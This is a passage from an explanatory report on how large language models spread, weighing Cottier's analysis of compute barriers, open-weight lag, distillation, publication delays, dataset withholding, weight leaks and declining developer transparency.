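The model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms, and that developers have only the abilities of the models they train themselves. The first two assumptions understate the leaders' advantage. Pilz and colleagues note that the biggest spenders have raised their budgets faster than others and may keep some of their technical advances private. The advantage can also shrink, because cheaper training lets others catch up once extra performance stops being useful, as happened with software that reads handwritten digits. The model is conceptual, so it shows how both effects can occur at once but not how large either has been.

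Compute stopped being much of a barrier to building 2020-level models such as GPT-3, but it remained one for the most expensive training runs. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1E+25 FLOP to train, about 67 times as much as GPT-3. By June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, developers had announced more than 30 models above 1E+25 FLOP. Yet when Epoch AI searched for models of this size, it listed only seven developers known to have enough hardware for large-scale training: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. The list is incomplete, since Anthropic had also trained a model at that scale, but it is much shorter than any plausible list of companies able to build another GPT-3.

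However, a model trained with much less compute can be about as capable as one trained with more. The Epoch AI data also includes scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148.2. Grok 4, a closed model that xAI had released six months earlier, scored 147.4. Kimi's training used an estimated 5.8E+24 FLOP and Grok's an estimated 5.0E+26, about 86 times as much.

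That ratio is very unreliable. In Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024), a compute estimate marked "likely", like Kimi's, may be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and one marked "speculative", like Grok's, by a factor of 30. At the extremes of these ranges, Kimi could have used more compute than Grok. But if the central estimates are roughly right, a developer with much less compute needed only six months to match one of the largest training runs in the data.

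This is a problem for rules that use training compute to decide which models need oversight. The European Union's AI Act sets a reporting threshold at 10^25 FLOP. On the central estimate, Kimi K2.5 used less compute than that, yet it scores far above GPT-4, which used more. Rahman and colleagues suggested in 2024 that so many models would soon pass such thresholds that governments might have to raise them over time to keep the focus on leading models. Raising them would limit how many models need oversight, but it would also exempt more models like Kimi.

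### When somebody publishes the weights

Cottier also relied on model weights being closed, but this did not last for models somewhat behind the frontier. In *Almost half of large-scale models have published, downloadable weights*, Cottier, You and Martemianova (2024) counted 84 models with downloadable weights above 1E+23 FLOP by June 2024. Most were trained with less than 1E+24 FLOP, well below the largest closed models.

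Open-weight models have since come much closer to the best closed ones in ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a public closed model first matched each leading open-weight model's score on an index designed to track progress over time. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

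By a similar measure, outsiders waited at least 23 months for the weights of a model comparable to GPT-3, or 26 months if OPT-175B does not count. The delay has since fallen to about three months.

The 93 days are a snapshot. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Raschka also found that other major open-weight models had been anywhere from 71 days (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B) to 175 days (Ergo) behind on the day of their release. Other estimates are a little longer:

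- Epoch AI put the average lag for 2026 at four months in May, up from about three the previous October. The difference in ability was similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.
- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.
- For hacking and other cyber abilities, Epoch AI estimated six to seven months in October 2026. Two months earlier, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) had reported a British government institute's estimate of four to seven months.

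The longer lag in cyber abilities matters because they are among those people most want to keep from spreading. All the estimates also exclude models that laboratories keep to themselves, so the gap between what outsiders can download and what the leading laboratories have is probably wider than estimated. Even so, a delay of several months gives defenders much less time to prepare than the two-year delay after GPT-3.

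Amazon, Meta and Alibaba, the companies behind these open-weight models, can pay for large training runs, and each chose to give some of the results away. Compute still limits who can make such models, but it does little to limit who can have them a few months later. Similarly, export controls on chips can raise the cost of training for a rival country's developers, but they cannot remove weights that are already online, and a developer in the country imposing the controls may publish its own.

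Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs, weakens the argument for compute even where weights stay closed. The copier needs only enough access to collect good answers. Because it learns from the results of earlier training, it may need much less compute to train its own model than the original developer did. Pilz and colleagues leave out this route because they assume in their model that developers have only the abilities they produce themselves. Distillation could help explain how Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 with apparently so little compute, but so could better algorithms, and estimates of training compute cannot distinguish between the two.

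Decentralised training, which spreads one training run across many sites, could help developers avoid oversight. Pilz and colleagues want governments to watch the largest clusters because the most capable models probably come from them, but a developer who could divide the work among smaller sites might never need a cluster large enough to attract attention. The developer would still have to pay for all the computation, so decentralised training would be less help to those who cannot afford it.

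## What does the report advise on publication, data and security, and what have developers done?

Cottier left compute governance to other writers, and his own proposals concern what developers should withhold. In the Rethink Priorities summary, he ranks algorithmic insights first among the artifacts that can do harm when developers publish them, followed by training data, trained models, software tools and training code.

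Cottier put insights first because Google and DeepMind had lacked only an insight. Published code and datasets mostly helped EleutherAI and Meta, which were not leading developers. Cottier was 90% confident that training code released a year or more after a model would speed up the top developers by no more than a month.

Cottier estimates that published hyperparameters save a copier 8% of the compute. He first guessed that finding good settings takes 35% of a project's total compute, then gave three times as much weight to an industry researcher's figure of about 10%, which brought the estimate to 16%. He halved this because a copier could otherwise have borrowed settings from similar models. For a project like OPT-175B, the saving is about $440,000 (90% CI: $68,000–$1.6M). A major insight can save much more. Training a smaller model on more text cuts the compute for a GPT-3 equivalent's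 final run by nearly 40%, even after the correction by Besiroglu and colleagues.

The rest of the order fits the evidence less well. Cottier estimates that the lack of open training code delayed EleutherAI about twice as long as the lack of a ready-made dataset did, yet he ranks data above code. He ranks software tools fourth, although he gave them the top score for speeding up past diffusion. He may have chosen this order because he expected data to become more valuable.

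Trained models come third, partly because the weights of GPT-3-like models were released only after the leading developers had better models. Cottier guessed that the release of OPT-175B and BLOOM would bring forward progress on particular tasks by half a month (90% CI: 0–2 months) and would do little to help develop more advanced models. That argument is weaker now that open-weight models follow the best closed ones by a few months and other developers can train on their outputs. However, Cottier also argued that compute and talent would hold back new models even if weights were released sooner, and this is probably still true for the largest training runs.

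The ranking looks wrong for misuse, because someone who wants to use a dangerous ability needs a model that has it, and knowing a scaling law doesn't give them one. The ranking makes most sense if, as Cottier assumes, misaligned AI is the greater danger, because then it matters more who can build the next model.

### Private talks and delayed papers

Cottier's first proposal is that policy teams at AI laboratories hold more private discussions with top developers about the risks of disclosing key insights. He thought Google's researchers were the most important to talk to, because Google had the most resources and had been less consistent about publication than OpenAI or DeepMind. He guessed that if respected researchers started these talks with carefully prepared arguments, there was a 20% chance (90% CI: 1–50%) that top developers would publish one fewer insight a year as important as the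 Chinchilla scaling laws.

That is an intuitive guess with a very wide range, but talks take few resources, so even a small chance of success could justify them. They would matter most where a company has reasons both to publish and to keep its work secret. Secrecy protects a commercial lead, but publishing makes results more credible and attracts researchers who want others to see their work. All nine developers in the case studies published details of their model's design and training, including those that kept the model closed.

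Developers can also delay publication. Cottier estimated that OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper by four months and DeepMind delayed the Gopher paper by nine, counting from when each paper could have been ready. For GPT-3, his best guess was that training finished seven months before publication, and he subtracted three months for evaluation and writing. Both delays seemed partly intended to slow wide access to a powerful model.

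Cottier thought the publication delays probably slowed diffusion significantly, but he did not estimate by how much. But a senior member of OpenAI told Toby Shevlane that "it's months, it doesn't really count". The same person described the strain of waiting while a rival might publish first. If seeing GPT-3 prompted other laboratories to scale up, its four-month delay could have held them back by up to four months. The benefit of Gopher's longer delay is harder to see, since GPT-3 had already shown that scaling worked.

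A developer may publish early because it expects to be more responsible than whoever would otherwise publish first. Cottier wanted developers to check whether they were really in a race to publish. He estimated that GPT-3 brought its rivals' work forward by six months, which suggests that OpenAI could have waited a while before publishing, though he lacked the evidence to be confident of that.

### Keeping datasets private

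Cottier advised developers and data curators not to open-source large new datasets. If enough people wanted the data, the owner could offer structured access, which would let others train models on the data without receiving a copy. As far as he knew, the idea was new. He wanted owners to set up this access early, in case data became scarcer and therefore easier to control.

The leading developers had little need for this advice, since only one of the nine models Cottier studied, GPT-NeoX-20B, came with its full training dataset. EleutherAI's volunteers had built that dataset, the Pile, without any funding, and Meta then used part of it to train OPT-175B. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that the Pile is small enough to host fairly easily and has contributed to many later datasets and models, including Meta's LLaMA.

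Open datasets like the Pile can spread widely, but withholding them may achieve little. Volunteers assembled the Pile, so any company able to pay for training could build a similar dataset. Cottier estimated the cost of collecting a raw dataset like GPT-3's at $660,000 (90% CI: $270,000–$1.3M), a small part of the cost of such a project. The advice to withhold datasets makes more sense for data that is hard to replace, such as expert answers or carefully filtered text.

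Such data seems to have become more valuable. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, includes a projection that developers could run out of human-written text between 2026 and 2032. It also found no definitive evidence that AI-generated text can fully replace human text in pretraining. Better curation can compensate for a smaller model. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B has almost 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4 but gets comparable results on several benchmarks. The report attributes this to pruning, deduplicating and curating the data. These findings support Cottier's decision to rank data so high, though data was a weak obstacle in his own case studies.

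Structured access to data has practical problems that structured access to a model does not. The data's owner would presumably have to run the training or find someone trusted to do it, which could cost far more than collecting the data. Developers also like to inspect their data, and a trained model can sometimes reproduce passages from it. Cottier recommended at least two days' research into whether the scheme was technically feasible, another two into whether users would accept it, and a week into whether data owners would cooperate or want payment. He also wondered whether companies that sell data-labelling services would vet their customers.

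### Leaks and theft

Cottier's third proposal was that top developers spend more on information security, which protects their systems and files, and on operations security, which keeps outsiders from piecing together what a project is doing. He had not studied the costs and benefits closely enough to say what they should spend the money on.

Cottier's case studies contained no thefts, but they did contain hints of leaks. At least two people at leading laboratories agreed, in informal conversation, that information sometimes leaks between developers. A magazine article also seemed to describe OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, or an early version of it, 11 months before the company announced it. One security specialist could name only one theft of a model, an exercise in which Microsoft's own team of test attackers used phishing.

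The weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023, within months of the report, according to the EA Crux Project, an online reference work on AI risk. Meta had been offering them to approved researchers, much as it had with OPT-175B. Cottier had estimated that about 1,000 people (90% CI: 200–3,000) could qualify for access to OPT-175B. A developer that approves so many people has little control over the weights, because any recipient can pass the files on and the developer cannot recall them. Under structured access, the weights stay on the owner's computers, so users have no files to leak, though an employee or a hacker could still leak them.

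A leak also lets others improve the model cheaply. According to the EA Crux Project, Stanford's Alpaca project showed that about $600 was enough to fine-tune LLaMA to match GPT-3.5, a successor to GPT-3, on many tasks. The models may still differ greatly on other tasks, but the fine-tuning cost a tiny fraction of what it takes to train either model from scratch.

The leak shows how quickly a route Cottier had set aside could become important, though it does not overturn his finding that models had spread mainly through publication, replication and incremental research up to 2022. A leak also bypasses the obstacles he found most significant, because anyone who receives the weights needs neither the money nor the skill to train the model.

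### Did the leading developers publish less?

Cottier was 70% confident that the top three developers (then Google, DeepMind and OpenAI) would be more closed on average than over the previous three years. He expected four incentives for secrecy to get stronger as models improved: keeping a technical lead, protecting commercial secrets, avoiding regulators' attention, and preventing misuse and the bad publicity it brings.

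The forecast was right. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most compute-intensive models. OpenAI had published GPT-3's parameter count and dataset size. Secrecy about code has also spread well beyond those companies. In 2020, about as many notable models had open-source training code as had none available. In 2025, developers withheld training code for 80 of the 95 notable models and made it open source for four. The 95 models were hand-picked, so the proportions are only a rough guide to the whole industry, but selection is unlikely to explain such a large change.

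A second measure points the same way but is less reliable. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. OpenAI lost 14 points, Google six and Anthropic five. But the scoring had changed, and the team had made several indicators harder to meet, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Anthropic also did not submit a report in 2025, so the researchers gathered its information themselves. These changes could easily explain the drops of five and six points.

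OpenAI's most recent disclosures suggest that what companies publish has changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the model's safety tests, and the company revised it within a week to explain the tests' limits. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), produced under the EU's AI Act, describes the types and quantities of training data. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company said it had used more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas. In its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI attributes the model's better alignment to improvements ranging from the mix of pretraining data to grading during reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. This description is too general for a rival to copy the method. As the summary of training data shows, the law can now push developers to disclose information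 that they have commercial reasons to withhold.

Cottier's second forecast, made with 65% confidence, was that Google would open-source fewer of its best language models. By then Google had published the weights of T5 in 2019 and Switch Transformer in 2021, but not those of LaMDA or PaLM. Iulia Turc, the former Google engineer, told Cottier that ethical concerns were the main reason for withholding the models she knew about. Google has since released smaller open-weight models under the name Gemma, but it keeps its flagship Gemini models closed, and Wan and colleagues do not name Google among the developers with open flagships. So this forecast was right too, but it was fairly safe, because Google had already stopped releasing its best models when Cottier made it.

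He also expected other developers to react against this secrecy. He was 70% confident that for the next five years at least one developer would stay within a year of the best models and want to share its work. After more than three years, this has held comfortably so far. But companies that publish weights are not necessarily open about everything else. Wan and colleagues gave DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, an average transparency score of only 30 out of 100.

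### The case for openness

Critics of restriction argue that it prevents outsiders from checking what developers say. Stanford HAI warns that without training code, researchers struggle to reproduce results, audit how a company built its model, or test its safety claims. Meta gave a similar reason for releasing OPT-175B, saying restricted access had slowed work on problems such as bias and toxic output.

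Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) also argue in *Position Paper* that if today's models are fairly safe and later ones will be more dangerous, now is the time to let safety researchers study the current ones closely, and that delay could make the later models riskier. They warn that tight restrictions could prevent useful applications and leave a few companies or governments with most of the power over AI. For instance, speakers of less common languages may depend on someone outside the company being able to fine-tune a model for them.

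The economic benefits of open-weight models are harder to establish. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. Downloads show that people want these models, which is weaker evidence than a measured benefit. The paper found few studies of what open-weight models contribute to the economy, and it relies on an estimate that open science in general adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU's GDP.

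Fewer people can use an open model than the word "open" suggests. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish between releasing a model and making it usable. Running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on one's own hardware took at least eight high-end chips, which cost about $200,000, though renting is cheaper. A closed model with a simple interface can be easier to use, for both beneficial and harmful purposes. By Cottier's figures, generating 150 million words with BLOOM cost $240 in computing but required a highly able computer science graduate and three months of effort. The same output through OpenAI's API cost $4,000 and required almost no skill.

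The main argument against releasing a model's weights is that nobody can take them back. In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, a speaker from the research organisation FAR.AI welcomed open-weight models for spreading power and helping independent researchers, but warned that people intent on misuse will choose whichever model is most vulnerable. A careful laboratory therefore achieves less by withholding its weights if another publishes a model that is nearly as capable.

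Cottier responds to the case for openness by arguing that developers can hold back harmful artifacts and still spread helpful ones. But his *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022) leaves it to later research to determine which artifacts are harmful and which are helpful.

Deciding what to share is hardest when the same artifact can help and harm. A tool for deploying models responsibly is an easy case, but the same model weights can help a safety researcher and a criminal, and a scaling law can help governments anticipate new abilities while helping rivals build them. For artifacts like these, who receives them matters more than which ones are shared. Kembery and colleagues propose deciding separately who gets access, to which part of a model, and what they may do with it. Cottier's support for structured access to leading models fits this approach, but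 he did not settle who should decide. Kembery and colleagues doubt that companies have the right incentives, and say that experts lack the evidence to weigh the risks and benefits of each kind of access.

Independent evaluators could make some selective sharing possible. For example, a company could show an evaluator internal evidence of how fast its research is speeding up, then remove anything that would help competitors from the published report. This would be close to what Cottier wanted, because an outsider could check the evidence without rivals learning from it. But the public would have to trust the evaluator's reading of evidence that the public could not see, and the company would have a commercial reason for the cuts as well as a safety one.

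Much of the industry's secrecy is not selective in Cottier's sense. Wan and colleagues found that companies disclose little about how people use their models or how those models affect the economy, and that none adequately reports how much its training data overlaps with the tests it uses to measure performance. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024, but none of them in 2025. Disclosing training compute might help a competitor, but hiding the overlap with test questions seems unlikely to make anyone safer. Cottier correctly predicted that developers would publish less, but commercial incentives have led them to withhold information that outsiders need as well as information that could be dangerous.
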